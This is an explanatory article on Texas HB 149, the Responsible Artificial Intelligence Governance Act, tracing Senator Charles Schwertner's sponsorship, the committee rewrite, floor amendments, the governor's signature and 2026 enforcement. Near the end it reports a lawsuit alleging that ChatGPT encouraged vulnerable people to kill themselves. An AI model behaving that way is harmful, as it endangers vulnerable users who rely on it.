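# Charles Schwertner's Senate sponsorship of Texas HB 149 and his public statements on it

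## How HB 149 came to Schwertner in the Senate

HB 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (often called TRAIGA in news coverage), regulates how government agencies and private companies may build and use artificial intelligence (AI) in Texas. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican from Southlake, wrote the bill and filed it in the Texas House on March 14, 2025. Senator Charles Schwertner, a Republican from Georgetown, sponsored it in the Senate. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on June 22, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

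Schwertner is an orthopedic surgeon who has represented Senate District 5, eleven counties in central and east Texas, since 2013. His official biography, *Senator Charles Schwertner*, also lists him as chairman of the Business and Commerce Committee, the eleven-member panel that considered HB 149. He has little documented early work on privacy, and it leans toward reducing paperwork for businesses. In 2013 he wrote SB 1609, which gave companies more flexibility in training staff on health privacy, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2013). His SB 1610 of the same year let companies notify residents of certain other states about a data breach under either their own state's law or Texas law, according to Workplace Privacy Report.

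Schwertner had his own AI bill in 2025, and it was fairly strict. SB 815 prohibits utilization review agents, the firms that decide for health insurers whether a treatment is medically necessary, from letting an automated system make a decision against the patient "wholly or partly" (Texas Senate Research Center, *Bill Analysis* of SB 815, 2025). The sponsor's original statement of intent covered only the use of AI as the "sole basis" for refusing care, so the final text went further. Schwertner filed SB 815 on January 16, 2025, two months before HB 149 was filed, and his committee approved it by 9 votes to 2, according to the header of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* (2025).

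### How a House bill passes the Texas Senate

A bill that has passed the House needs a senator to sponsor it, present it and work to advance it through the Senate. The lieutenant governor, who presides over the Senate, refers the bill to a committee, and the committee's chair decides whether and when to hear it. The committee may send the bill on unchanged or replace its full text with a committee substitute. Senators can then amend the bill on the floor before the final vote. If the Senate's version differs from the House's, the House must accept the changes (concurrence) or ask for a conference committee to settle the differences.

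HB 149 went from committee referral to House concurrence in about five weeks. Plural's *HB 149*, a legislative tracking page, dates the referral to April 24, the first committee hearing to May 1, the committee's vote to May 20, Senate passage to May 23 and House concurrence to May 30. Schwertner was both the bill's sponsor and the chair of the committee that had to hear it.

### Capriglione, Parker and HB 1709

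The bill's history goes back to 2023, when the legislature created an Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council to study how state agencies were using AI. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick chose Senator Tan Parker, a Republican from Flower Mound, as its co-chair (Lieutenant Governor of Texas, 2024). A House select committee on AI and emerging technologies recommended, among other things, a regulatory sandbox, which would let approved companies test AI systems for a limited time with some state rules waived.

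Capriglione had earlier championed the state's data privacy law. He and Parker met with experts in AI, technology and consumer advocacy, and those meetings led to two bills, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry*. Parker's bill covered AI in government agencies. Capriglione's bill, HB 1709, was his first attempt to regulate the private sector.

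Schwertner's committee was meanwhile studying AI too. In the Lieutenant Governor of Texas' *2024 Interim Legislative Charges* (2024), Patrick set the topics for Senate committees to examine before the 2025 session and assigned AI to Business and Commerce. Schwertner chaired a hearing on August 27, 2024, where state agencies described how they used AI, and doctors, film companies and musicians described their worries about it. The Texas Senate Committee on Business and Commerce sent Patrick the resulting *Interim Report to the 89th Legislature* (2024) on December 20, with Schwertner named as chair.

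The committee recommended "comprehensive model legislation". It called for bias audits of all AI algorithms in critical sectors such as health care, finance, employment and insurance, and for a right to human review of AI-driven decisions. Anyone deploying an AI system would have to disclose when and how they used it. The committee also wanted to avoid stifling innovation, but several of its proposals would have put substantial duties on private companies.

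Capriglione filed HB 1709, a similar bill, three days later. According to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, its central category was "high-risk" systems, those that are a substantial factor in a "consequential decision" about a person's job, loan, housing, insurance, medical care or parole, among other things (AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*). A factor was substantial only if the decision-maker weighed it more heavily than any other.

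Developers of such systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and give each deployer, the business using the system, a written report on the system's limits. Deployers had to complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of any substantial modification. Consumers had to be told, before or during the interaction, that they were dealing with an AI system and that it might make a consequential decision about them.

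In December 2024, before the bill had a number, a coalition of groups wrote to House members opposing a draft that was already circulating. In the letter, published as the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*, the groups accepted that the draft was well-intentioned but objected to its compliance costs and its resemblance to laws in California and Colorado. The copy from Texas Policy Research (2024) also includes the argument that the costs would drive investment out of the state and fall hardest on small local innovators. HB 1709 as filed at least partly addressed the concern about small innovators by exempting small businesses as the federal Small Business Administration defines them.

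Capriglione had also narrowed the definition of discrimination. The draft, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, counted unlawful "differential treatment or impact" on a protected group as discrimination. The filed bill covered discrimination that violated existing state or federal law and did not mention impact.

Critics continued to object. In January 2025, *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* (Meyer, 2025) compared the coming fight to the one over California's AI bill, which had been vetoed the previous September. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained of "bureaucratic hurdles" in remarks that Biometric Update later quoted. The technology industry called HB 1709 too broad and too burdensome, and the bill never reached a House committee. The politics in Washington had also changed. *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas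 Responsible AI Governance Act*, from TCAI, an advocacy group that follows state AI bills, contrasts the bipartisan concern about AI in late 2024 with the mood after President Trump took office in January 2025.

The most prominent Texan to object was Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the US Senate Commerce Committee. Privacy Daily's *Texas Senate Passes Responsible AI Governance Measure* (2025) reports that he called the original bill, HB 1709, "heavy-handed" in a statement on April 7, 2025. He also wrote to the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, to attack its advocacy for state AI laws in Texas and elsewhere, which he said "mirrored strict EU-style AI regulations" (MLex's *US Senator Cruz attacks Future of Privacy Forum AI advocacy* (2025)). The April statement cannot have caused the rewrite, because Capriglione had replaced HB 1709 more than three weeks earlier, but it may have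 discouraged Texas legislators from restoring what he had cut.

### The narrower bill and the House vote

HB 149 dropped the high-risk category, the impact assessments that came with it, and most of the duties on companies. Its remaining rules for the private sector were mainly prohibitions on intentional misuse. MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* predicted in March that these cuts would win over more of the business community, but questioned whether they would be enough to pass the bill.

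The filed text, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, kept one of the broader consumer protections. People could appeal an AI system's decision if it harmed their health, welfare, safety or fundamental rights, and could ask the deployer to explain the system's role. Schwertner's committee had recommended something close to this in December, but the enforcement chapter the committee sent to the Senate floor in May contains no such right.

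HB 149 has five main parts, which the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) sets out section by section. Government agencies must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. The bill bans certain practices, including building a system to encourage suicide and "social scoring" by government, which means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits in ways that lead to unfair treatment. The attorney general enforces these rules and must give a violator written notice and 60 days to fix the problem before suing. A sandbox lets approved companies test their systems for up to 36 months, with extensions for good cause. The fifth part creates an advisory state AI council.

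In the House, the bill went to the Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency, which took testimony on March 26 and approved a substitute on April 2. The full House gave it preliminary approval on April 22, with ten votes against, according to NY1. One came from Brian Harrison, a Republican from Midlothian, who called the bill "hyper regulatory" and feared it would weaken the country's position against China. Critics had made much the same complaint about HB 1709, though HB 149 no longer included most of that bill's duties on businesses.

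The House passed the bill 146 to 3 the next day, according to TCAI's *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025). Capriglione added two amendments on the floor, one to keep AI systems from infringing constitutional rights and one against AI-generated child pornography and certain other sexually explicit material. The Senate received the bill on April 24 and referred it to Business and Commerce the same day.

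### Schwertner's own bill, SB 2966

Schwertner had by then filed his own general AI bill, though it contained very little. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2966* defines "artificial intelligence system" and "consequential decision", then in a single sentence requires any private company that uses AI to make a consequential decision to establish a "framework" that protects consumers. The bill does not define a framework or name anyone to check whether a company has one, and it sets a maximum penalty of one dollar.

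Even the one-dollar penalty would have been hard to collect, because it applies to a company that "violates this section", and that section contains only the penalty. The duty to adopt a framework is in the section before it. Someone drafting a law for actual use would probably have corrected this.

The bill looks like a placeholder that Schwertner filed so he could substitute a fuller text later. This is an inference from its wording and timing; he does not appear to have explained the bill in public. LegiPlex's *Texas 2025*, a list of the session's bills, shows that the bill was filed on March 14, the same day as HB 149 and the deadline for filing most bills that session. The Texas Senate's *Senate Floor Action for 4/7/2025* (2025) records the bill's referral to Business and Commerce, where Schwertner, as chair, could have scheduled a hearing. LegiPlex lists no later step.

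SB 2966 was closer in subject to HB 1709, Capriglione's first bill, than to HB 149. Its definition of a consequential decision uses HB 1709's test, a "material, legal, or similarly significant" effect on a consumer, but omits that bill's list of areas such as housing and employment. If Schwertner did mean to fill in SB 2966, he would probably have added rules for companies that use AI to make decisions about people, the part of HB 1709 that Capriglione had just dropped.

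The definition of an AI system, however, suggests a link between SB 2966 and HB 149. In the version that left Schwertner's committee, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), the definition matches SB 2966's almost word for word. The main difference is that SB 2966 covers "machine learning-based" systems and HB 149 covers "machine-based" ones, a wider class. HB 149 as filed had a different definition, carried over from HB 1709, so the new wording was added between March 14 and May 21.

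There is only weak evidence that Schwertner's bill supplied the language. Colorado's 2024 AI law already had the same wording, including "machine-based", and Parker's bill on government AI uses a looser version of it.

### Why Schwertner and not Parker

Parker seemed the more obvious sponsor. He had co-chaired the advisory council and worked with Capriglione on the meetings that led to HB 1709. The two men were already partners on Parker's own bill, SB 1964, so it would not have been surprising for Parker to carry HB 149 in return. The House substitute for SB 1964, the Texas Legislature's *C.S.S.B. No. 1964*, lists Capriglione as its sponsor. Parker introduced SB 1964 on March 5, 2025, and it became law on June 20, according to BillTrack50's *TX SB1964*.

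Neither Schwertner nor Capriglione is known to have publicly given a reason for the choice. The referral to Schwertner's committee, Business and Commerce, does not explain it, because AI bills usually went there that spring. Parker's SB 1964 passed through the same committee, according to its history on FastDemocracy, and Parker remained its author throughout.

One possible explanation is that Parker handled government AI and Schwertner the private sector. SB 2966 fits this explanation because it dealt only with private companies, but HB 149 fits it less well because by April many of its provisions concerned government agencies.

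A more practical reason may have been timing. HB 149 reached the Senate on April 24 and the session ended on June 2, which left less than six weeks for a hearing, a committee vote, floor passage and a return to the House. As committee chair, Schwertner could set the hearing himself, and he held it one week after the bill arrived.

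## The committee hearing and the rewritten bill

### The hearing on May 1

The Business and Commerce Committee heard HB 149 on the afternoon of May 1, 2025. It had met at 8:01 AM, worked through other bills and stopped at 9:55 for the day's Senate session. Schwertner restarted the meeting at 12:45 PM, and vice chair Phil King then took the chair so that Schwertner could present the bill, according to the Texas Senate Committee on Business & Commerce's *Minutes* (2025). King had also taken the chair that morning for another of Schwertner's bills.

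The committee heard four bills in the 48 minutes after the break, finishing at 1:33 PM. HB 149 was first. The others were SB 229 and SB 2566, both by Senator Royce West, and SB 1749, which Senator Robert Nichols explained for its absent author. The committee's minutes don't list a separate time for each bill, so it is unclear how long the committee spent on HB 149. The committee closed public testimony on HB 149 and left the bill pending, which postponed the vote to a later meeting.

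Six people testified, according to the Texas Senate Committee on Business & Commerce's *Witness List* (2025). Two registered "for" the bill: Dominic Cruciani, a lawyer from Houston who spoke for himself, and David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank in Austin. Four registered "on" it:

- Ann Baddour of Texas Appleseed, a public-interest law group
- Glenn Hamer, president of the Texas Association of Business
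- Renzo Soto of TechNet, a technology industry association
- Petrus Wassdorf of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company

A witness who registers "on" a bill takes no formal side. State agencies register this way to answer questions, and interest groups often do so to ask for changes without opposing the bill outright.

Nobody registered against HB 149. Seven more people registered without speaking and one sent only written testimony, all either for the bill or "on" it. They included staff from the attorney general's office and the Department of Information Resources (DIR), the state's technology agency, which would run much of the new system. The City of San Antonio registered in favour, which is a little surprising because the bill overrides any city rule on the use of AI systems.

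The lack of opposition suggests that Capriglione's cuts to HB 1709 had worked, though the two business associations that testified did not register in support.

### What the witnesses said

Dunmoyer testified "in strong support", according to a Texas Scorecard report carried by The Dallas Express. He said the bill came out of a years-long process and that businesses were leaving states that had legislated too quickly. The report does not quote him naming any. The coalition against HB 1709 had used a similar argument about investment to try to stop that bill.

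Cruciani argued that current law is outdated and that HB 149 would protect consumers while leaving developers free to innovate. In testimony published by the Texas Public Policy Foundation, he called AI development in Texas "the Wild West" and the bill "a new sheriff in this digital town". The Texas Tribune later printed nearly the same phrase just before a paraphrase of Schwertner, so readers could easily mistake it for the senator's.

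Hamer said that Texas was already becoming a world leader in AI. The official record shows that Soto and Wassdorf testified but not what they told the committee. Clearview AI had an obvious interest in the bill because it built its facial recognition database from images it collected online. HB 149 restricts the commercial use of such images and government use of them to identify people.

Baddour, who directs Texas Appleseed's work on financial services, made the most specific criticism on record. She said her group did not necessarily oppose the bill but was concerned about oversight of the regulatory sandbox. It could be "hard to see when problematic practices are happening" until they had already done harm, she said, and she suggested giving the new state AI council the authority to examine companies in the sandbox.

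### How the sandbox works

A company that wants to test an AI system in the sandbox must apply to DIR. The company must describe the system and its intended use, assess the likely effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain how it would limit any harm. It must also prove that it complies with federal AI law. If DIR approves, the company can test the system on the Texas market for up to 36 months without the state licence or registration it would otherwise need. DIR can extend the test, and the bill sets no limit on the length of the extension.

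During the test, neither the attorney general nor a state agency can punish the company for breaking a rule that the programme has waived. The company must report to DIR every quarter on the system's performance, its efforts to reduce risks, and feedback from consumers and others affected. The council or a state agency can recommend that DIR remove a company whose system poses an undue risk to the public or breaks a law that still applies. The bill's prohibitions, such as those on unlawful discrimination and on encouraging suicide, always apply.

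Baddour's worry is fairly well founded under these rules. Companies write their own reports and submit them only every three months, and the bill does not require them to report a serious problem sooner. The bill requires DIR and the relevant agencies to oversee the companies but gives them no express power to inspect a company's system or records. Under the bill, the attorney general can demand information only after someone complains through a website that his office had until September 1, 2026, to set up.

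Most of the prohibitions that still apply cover only intentional misuse, so they would not cover many accidents. If a lender tested a system that turned down qualified borrowers because of a design error, it would not break the bill's discrimination rule, which requires intent, even if most of those borrowers belonged to one racial group. Federal lending law would still apply, but DIR would probably learn of the problem from a quarterly report or an angry borrower, after people had been denied loans.

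Examination powers would have let the council look for problems without waiting for a report. They would also have changed the council's role, since HB 149 makes it an advisory body that cannot issue binding rules or use any power the bill does not grant. An agency that already licenses lenders or doctors would probably be a better examiner, because it knows the field and would not need a new inspection staff.

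The Senate's rewrite moved partly toward Baddour's position. Under the Texas Legislature's *Committee Substitute for H.B. No. 149* (2025), a company needs approval from the agency that would normally regulate it as well as from DIR. The council can also recommend removing a company based on its own findings, whereas the House text relied on an agency's. However, under the rewrite the council receives reports from DIR instead of monitoring the sandbox itself, and it gains no examination powers. No public document connects any of these changes to Baddour's testimony.

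### The committee vote on May 20

The committee returned to HB 149 on May 20. King chaired again, and Senator Donna Campbell, a Republican from New Braunfels, offered the committee substitute. Schwertner explained how it differed from the House bill, and the committee adopted it without objection. All eleven members, including the four Democrats, then voted to send it to the full Senate, according to the Texas Senate Committee on Business & Commerce's *Minutes* (2025) for that day.

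Campbell also moved to recommend HB 149 for the Local and Uncontested Calendar, which the Senate uses for bills it expects to pass with little or no debate. Nobody objected, though Schwertner went on to offer three floor amendments on May 23.

Campbell's name is on the printed substitute, but she may not have written it. Committee members often offer substitutes for other people's bills, as King did on May 1 for Parker and two other senators. The minutes do not record who drafted the new text of HB 149 or Schwertner's explanation of it. The committee took no further testimony on the bill that day, so the May 1 witnesses never had a chance to discuss the rewritten version at a hearing.

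### What the substitute changed

Most of the important changes in the Senate substitute helped businesses, though a few made the bill stricter. The House had passed its own committee's version, the Texas Legislature's *Texas House Bill HB149 House Committee Report / Bill* (2025), with two floor amendments by Capriglione, the only ones adopted according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025). The table compares that engrossed text with the Senate substitute.

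| Subject | House text | Senate substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "AI system" | Machine learning and related technology that trains statistical models | Any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs |
| Health care | Notice of AI use can be part of the forms a patient signs | The provider must give notice by the first day of service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency |
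| Biometric data | A photo online does not by itself amount to consent | Same, unless the person posted it; new exemptions for security and crime |
| Insurers | Exempt from the discrimination rule if insurance law covers them | Same |
| Banks | No special rule | Federally insured institutions satisfy the discrimination rule by following banking law |
| Political viewpoint | No specific rule | Same |
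| State AI council | Ten members, including two nonvoting legislators | Seven members, all from the public |
| Penalties | $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, or up to $40,000 a day | Same |

The new definition of an AI system resembles the one in Schwertner's SB 2966 and is broader than the old one because it does not depend on machine learning. The House text still had the old definition, so Schwertner's committee made the change. This makes it somewhat more likely that the language came from SB 2966.

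The health care change also made the bill stricter. The general disclosure duty applies only to government agencies, but the substitute requires disclosure from "the provider of the service or treatment", which appears to include private doctors and hospitals.

The substitute loosened the bill's rules on biometric data for companies. Texas law already required companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing a fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan for a commercial purpose. Under the House text, having a photo on the internet would not by itself count as consent. The substitute made an exception for photos that people post of themselves, so a company could argue that posting a selfie is consent.

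The substitute also exempts AI systems for preventing or investigating fraud, harassment, security incidents or "any other illegal activity" from the biometric consent law. This exemption is wide because, unlike the separate one for training AI models, it does not exclude systems used to identify a particular person. Clearview AI, which sells mainly to police, looks like an obvious beneficiary, though there is no public evidence that it asked for the change.

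The Senate committee added an exemption for banks. The Texas Civil Justice League, a business-backed group that works on liability law, also credited the committee with exempting insurers, but the Texas Senate Research Center had already described that exemption in its April 30 analysis of the House text. Both exemptions are narrower than the League suggested, because they concern only the rule against discrimination. The bill's other prohibitions still apply to banks and insurers.

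TCJL's summary also listed a ban on political viewpoint discrimination that was no longer in the bill. The House committee's version would have barred online platforms from using AI to block, ban or "demonetize" people over their political speech. Capriglione's April 22 House floor amendment, published by the Texas Legislature, replaced this with a ban on AI systems built or used with the "sole intent" of infringing constitutional rights. The Senate committee kept that wording, which is much harder to violate because a company with any other purpose for its system has not acted with that sole intent.

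The Senate committee's substitute reduced the council from eight voting members to seven. The governor appoints three of them instead of four, so his appointees no longer make up half of the votes. The House version had the council "investigate and evaluate" whether technology companies were exerting undue influence over regulation or using AI to censor competitors and users. The substitute limited that work by deleting "investigate".

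The committee did not change the penalties, which are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that a company could have fixed, $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it could not fix, and $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation. But it made the process before a penalty somewhat easier on companies. In several places, the bill now lets the attorney general request only a "high-level" description of a system, though he can still ask for any other document he reasonably needs. A company that fixes a violation within the 60 days allowed no longer has to notify the council or, where feasible, the person who complained.

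TCJL still objected to the bill's enforcement provisions. It wanted a regulator to write detailed rules with industry's help. It argued that under HB 149, businesses would instead learn what the law means one lawsuit at a time. It also feared that Texas courts had no jurisdiction over some out-of-state developers, leaving a local business that used their systems to face the attorney general alone.

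The first complaint is fair, because the bill gives nobody the power to write rules explaining its prohibitions. The second seems overstated. A business that unknowingly deploys a harmful system would usually lack the intent most of the prohibitions require, and would have 60 days to fix the problem before the attorney general could sue.

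## Floor amendments, final passage and the governor's signature

HB 149 reached the Senate floor on Friday, May 23, 2025, three days after the committee's vote. According to LegiScan's *TX HB149* (2025), the committee had recommended it for the Local and Uncontested Calendar, but it went on the intent calendar, the regular list of bills senators plan to bring up for debate. It also gained a co-sponsor that day, whom Texas Policy Research's *HB 149 Legislative Priority* identifies as Royce West, a Democrat from Dallas.

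### The afternoon of May 23

To bring up HB 149, Schwertner had to ask the Senate to suspend its regular order of business, as it does for most bills. He made the motion but withdrew the bill before a vote. The Senate then passed two unrelated House bills, one on court-ordered treatment for chemical dependency and one on hiring at facilities that serve children. Schwertner tried again, and the Senate took up HB 149 by unanimous consent, according to the Texas *Senate Journal* (2025).

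The Journal doesn't record why Schwertner withdrew his first motion. A senator may have objected, leaving Schwertner to settle the matter off the floor. The wording slightly supports this, because the first motion lacks the phrase "by unanimous consent", as do the motions that afternoon for two bills that drew "nay" votes. But the clerk could hardly have recorded consent to a motion that was withdrawn. Schwertner may instead have needed a few more minutes to prepare his amendments.

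He offered three amendments, and the Senate adopted each without objection. Nobody else offered any.

### No new constitutional rights

The first amendment concerned Capriglione's ban on AI systems built or used with the "sole intent" of infringing constitutional rights. Schwertner added a sentence describing the ban as "remedial in purpose" and telling courts not to read it as creating or expanding any constitutional right.

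The Constitution mostly restrains governments, so a private social media company that deletes a user's post does not violate the user's First Amendment rights. But the ban applies to any "person", which includes companies, so a user could have argued that the legislature meant to give users those rights against private platforms. Schwertner's sentence makes that argument much harder. Without it, a court might have brought back part of the House committee's discarded rule on political speech.

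The ban now probably covers little beyond government bodies and perhaps companies working on their behalf. The word "remedial" could broaden its scope slightly, since courts tend to read remedial laws generously, but HB 149 already requires courts to construe it broadly.

### Public universities and hospital districts

Schwertner's second amendment defined "governmental entity" to cover bodies of the state, cities, counties and other local governments. The definition leaves out public universities and colleges, as well as hospital districts, the local governments that run many public hospitals in Texas.

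The exemption is narrower than it looks because only two of the bill's rules use the term. The table follows the wording of the enrolled bill, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Does it bind public universities and hospital districts? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring | A "governmental entity" | No |
| Ban on identifying people from biometric data or online images without consent, if this infringes their rights | A "governmental entity" | No |
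| Duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system | A "governmental agency" | Probably |
| Duty to tell patients about AI used in their care | The "provider of the service or treatment" | Yes |
| Bans on encouraging suicide, unlawful discrimination and certain other uses | A "person" | Probably |

HB 149 does not define "governmental agency". Courts usually assume that different words in the same law have different meanings, and a state university is a government agency in the ordinary sense, so a university probably still has to disclose that its chatbot is AI. A university could reply that the drafters used the terms loosely, since the bill's statement of purpose uses a third term, "state agencies", for the bodies that should give notice. If Schwertner wanted to exempt universities from the disclosure duty as well, the amendment probably did not do so.

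The last row is uncertain for a different reason. Texas's general rules for reading its codes count government bodies as "persons" unless the context suggests otherwise, and a university might argue that the context does so here.

The exemption from the biometric rule should have a modest effect, because the rule applies only when gathering the data would infringe a right that the person already has, and the university would still have to respect that right. The exemption from the social scoring ban could matter more, because the ban covers some unfair treatment that might be legal otherwise. A public university could use AI to rate students on their social media posts and give the low scorers worse dormitory rooms without violating HB 149's social scoring rule, while a city housing agency that treated tenants the same way might violate it.

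The Journal does not record why Schwertner wanted the exemption. The University of Texas and Texas A&M systems both supplied information for the state's estimate of the bill's cost, but that does not show that they asked for the exemption.

### Duties without money

The third amendment probably matters most. It frees a state agency from any duty to act under HB 149 in a fiscal year for which the legislature has not specifically appropriated money for that duty. The agency may still use other funds to act. If it does not act, it must report this to the Legislative Budget Board, which prepares cost estimates for the legislature, and include the estimated cost of acting in its next budget request.

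The amendment covers most of what the state has to build under HB 149, including DIR's sandbox and the attorney general's complaint page. It applies only to state agencies, so cities and counties get no relief. All of the bans remain in place, so an agency cannot use a tight budget to justify social scoring.

The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025), dated May 26, put the cost of HB 149 at $24,937,448 through August 2027 and about $10.2 million a year after that. The state would need 20 new employees, 12 for the attorney general and 8 for the Department of Information Resources.

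About $15 million of the two-year total was for the attorney general's office, before benefits and operating costs for the new staff. More than half of that was for outside experts, such as machine learning engineers, who would help investigate companies and testify in court. Another $4.2 million was for technology, including the complaint page and case management software. DIR's share was about $8 million, mostly for cloud computing, security audits and other support for the sandbox. The Legislative Budget Board did not estimate how much the state would collect in penalties.

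HB 149 does not appropriate any money. The legislature could have funded the programme in the state budget, which it passes as a separate bill, but it is unclear whether it did. Schwertner's amendment gave agencies permission not to carry out the programme. It did not make the programme cheaper, since the budget board's cost estimate was the same on May 21, before the amendment, as after it.

A missing complaint page would also weaken enforcement, because the attorney general's power to demand information depends on complaints made through that page. He could still give notice and sue, but he would need evidence from elsewhere.

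### The final votes

The Texas Constitution requires each chamber to read a bill on three separate days unless members vote to waive the rule. The Senate waived it for HB 149 by 31 votes to 0 and then passed the bill by the same vote. One trade report gave the final vote as 30 to 1, but the Journal and the certificate at the end of the enrolled bill both record 31 to 0.

The House accepted the Senate's changes on May 30 by 121 votes to 17, with two members present but not voting. Only three members had voted against the bill in April. Because the House voted once on the whole package, the tally does not show which changes, if any, led members to oppose the bill. Some of the new opponents may have shared Brian Harrison's view that the bill regulated too much. Texas Policy Research had also urged legislators to vote against it, as the group later recalled in *National AI Report Raises Concerns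 About Texas HB 149*.

### Abbott's signature and the federal moratorium

The legislature sent HB 149 to Governor Abbott on June 2, and he signed it on June 22, the last day he could sign or veto bills from the session. If he had done neither, it would have become law without his signature.

Abbott attached a short message, which appears before the signed bill in the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025). Congress was then considering a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, and states that ignored the moratorium could have lost substantial federal funds. Abbott wrote that he was signing HB 149 "because it is unclear what federal law may ultimately say". He told executive agencies to take whatever action was necessary to protect federal funding if Congress did bar states from enforcing AI rules.

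In the message, Abbott did not praise HB 149 or say what he expected it to achieve. He seems to have treated it as a law Texas could set aside later if it became too expensive to keep.

It is less clear that Abbott could have made this happen. Texans elect their attorney general separately, and the governor does not direct the attorney general's lawsuits. Abbott's instruction could have stopped DIR from opening the sandbox, but the attorney general would probably have decided for himself whether to keep enforcing the prohibitions. A federal ban would have limited the attorney general regardless of what Abbott wanted.

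Ted Cruz, who had attacked HB 1709 in April, championed the moratorium in the US Senate, but on July 1 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill. Acuris' *Texas Adds New Type of State AI Law to U.S. Regulatory Mix* calls it a five-year moratorium, probably because its supporters had offered to halve its length in the last days of negotiation. The article also suggests that the vote left the Texas attorney general well placed to extend his lead in AI enforcement.

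In December 2025, President Trump tried a different approach, issuing an executive order on state AI laws. The order directs the US attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge unlawful state laws that harm innovation, according to the Louisiana Legislative Fiscal Office's *Fiscal Note* (2026), an analysis of a Louisiana AI bill.

The order is weaker than the moratorium would have been, because a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order and the task force would have to win in court. It also does not meet the condition in Abbott's message, which was a federal law against state enforcement. HB 149 seems an unlikely early target, since it puts few duties on private companies and many of its bans overlap with existing law. HB 1709, which would have required annual impact assessments, would have been a more obvious target.

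### The law in 2026

HB 149 took effect on January 1, 2026. GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work* reports that by its May 21 board meeting, DIR had published a standard notice, called AI System Facts, for state agencies and local governments to display when the public uses their AI systems. Agencies do not have to send their completed notices to DIR for review. DIR's executive director, Tony Sauerhoff, later told the board that the notice satisfies both HB 149 and Parker's SB 1964.

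The ready-made notice probably reduces the effect of Schwertner's third amendment on disclosure, since filling in a form requires little money. DIR also added questions about AI to its 2026 review of agencies' technology, in which every agency took part. HB 149 requires the review to include an inventory of AI systems.

The Texas Artificial Intelligence Council has been slower. Appointments to the council were still pending in the summer of 2026, more than half a year after the law took effect, according to GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. In November 2025, Abbott appointed eight people to a separate body, the Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's announcement, *Governor Abbott Appoints Eight To Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board* (2025).

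HB 149's sandbox is also easy to confuse with the one DIR has opened under SB 1964. That one is for government, and six state agencies are in the early stages of using it. HB 149's sandbox is for private companies, and there is no sign that any company has entered it. DIR must create it "in consultation with the council", which is difficult while the council has no members. A shortage of money could also explain the delay.

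It is unclear whether Attorney General Ken Paxton posted the complaint page by the September 1, 2026, deadline. An AI complaint form on his website would not prove he had, because a separate Texas law also requires him to create one. Counsel Stack's *Artificial Intelligence System Complaint Web Page* (2026) reproduces that law, which requires him to work with the Department of Information Resources. One page might satisfy both laws.

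There is also no known lawsuit under HB 149. Paxton may still have used the law, since companies could have received notices and fixed the problem within 60 days without the public hearing about it. But his frequent lawsuits against technology companies in that time have relied on other statutes. In May 2026 he sued Netflix, and separately Meta and WhatsApp, under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a general consumer protection law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026).

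Paxton's largest AI case followed the same pattern. On October 23, 2026, he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, as Klibanoff (2026) reports in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*. HB 149 has a rule on this subject, but the suit's only two counts are under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a state law on children's online safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026).

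Paxton does not appear to have explained the choice, but the text of HB 149 suggests some reasons. He would have had to show that OpenAI built or deployed ChatGPT in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm. It should be easier to prove that the company advertised an unsafe product as safe. He would also have had to wait 60 days after giving notice, and he could not have used the law against anything that happened before 2026.

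Avoiding these obstacles means accepting a smaller maximum penalty for each violation. Texas is seeking up to $10,000 per violation from OpenAI (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*), while HB 149 allows up to $200,000 for a violation that a company cannot fix.

In November 2026 Texans elected a new governor and a new attorney general who have both promised more regulation of industry and more consumer protection, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*. The new attorney general will control almost all enforcement of HB 149. If Abbott leaves his council seats empty, the new governor will fill three of the seven seats and choose the chair.

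## What Schwertner said the bill would do, compared with its text

Reporters quoted only a few sentences of what Schwertner said about HB 149. When he presented the bill to his committee on May 1, 2025, he said it aimed to "protect individual rights and privacy" while encouraging AI to advance safely in Texas, according to The Dallas Express. He said it would also let the attorney general investigate suspected violations, sue for civil penalties and seek court orders against violators. Privacy Daily reported that on May 23 he told the full Senate the bill took an "outcomes-based approach to the regulation of AI". He said it focused on "clearly-defined harms" and left companies "the flexibility to innovate around those concerns".

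The Texas Tribune also paraphrases Schwertner as saying at a committee hearing, probably the one on May 1, that HB 149 was an attempt to create guardrails that would protect people and still allow innovation. The word "guardrails" may be the reporter's. In the same article, Dunmoyer calls the attorney general the "new sheriff."

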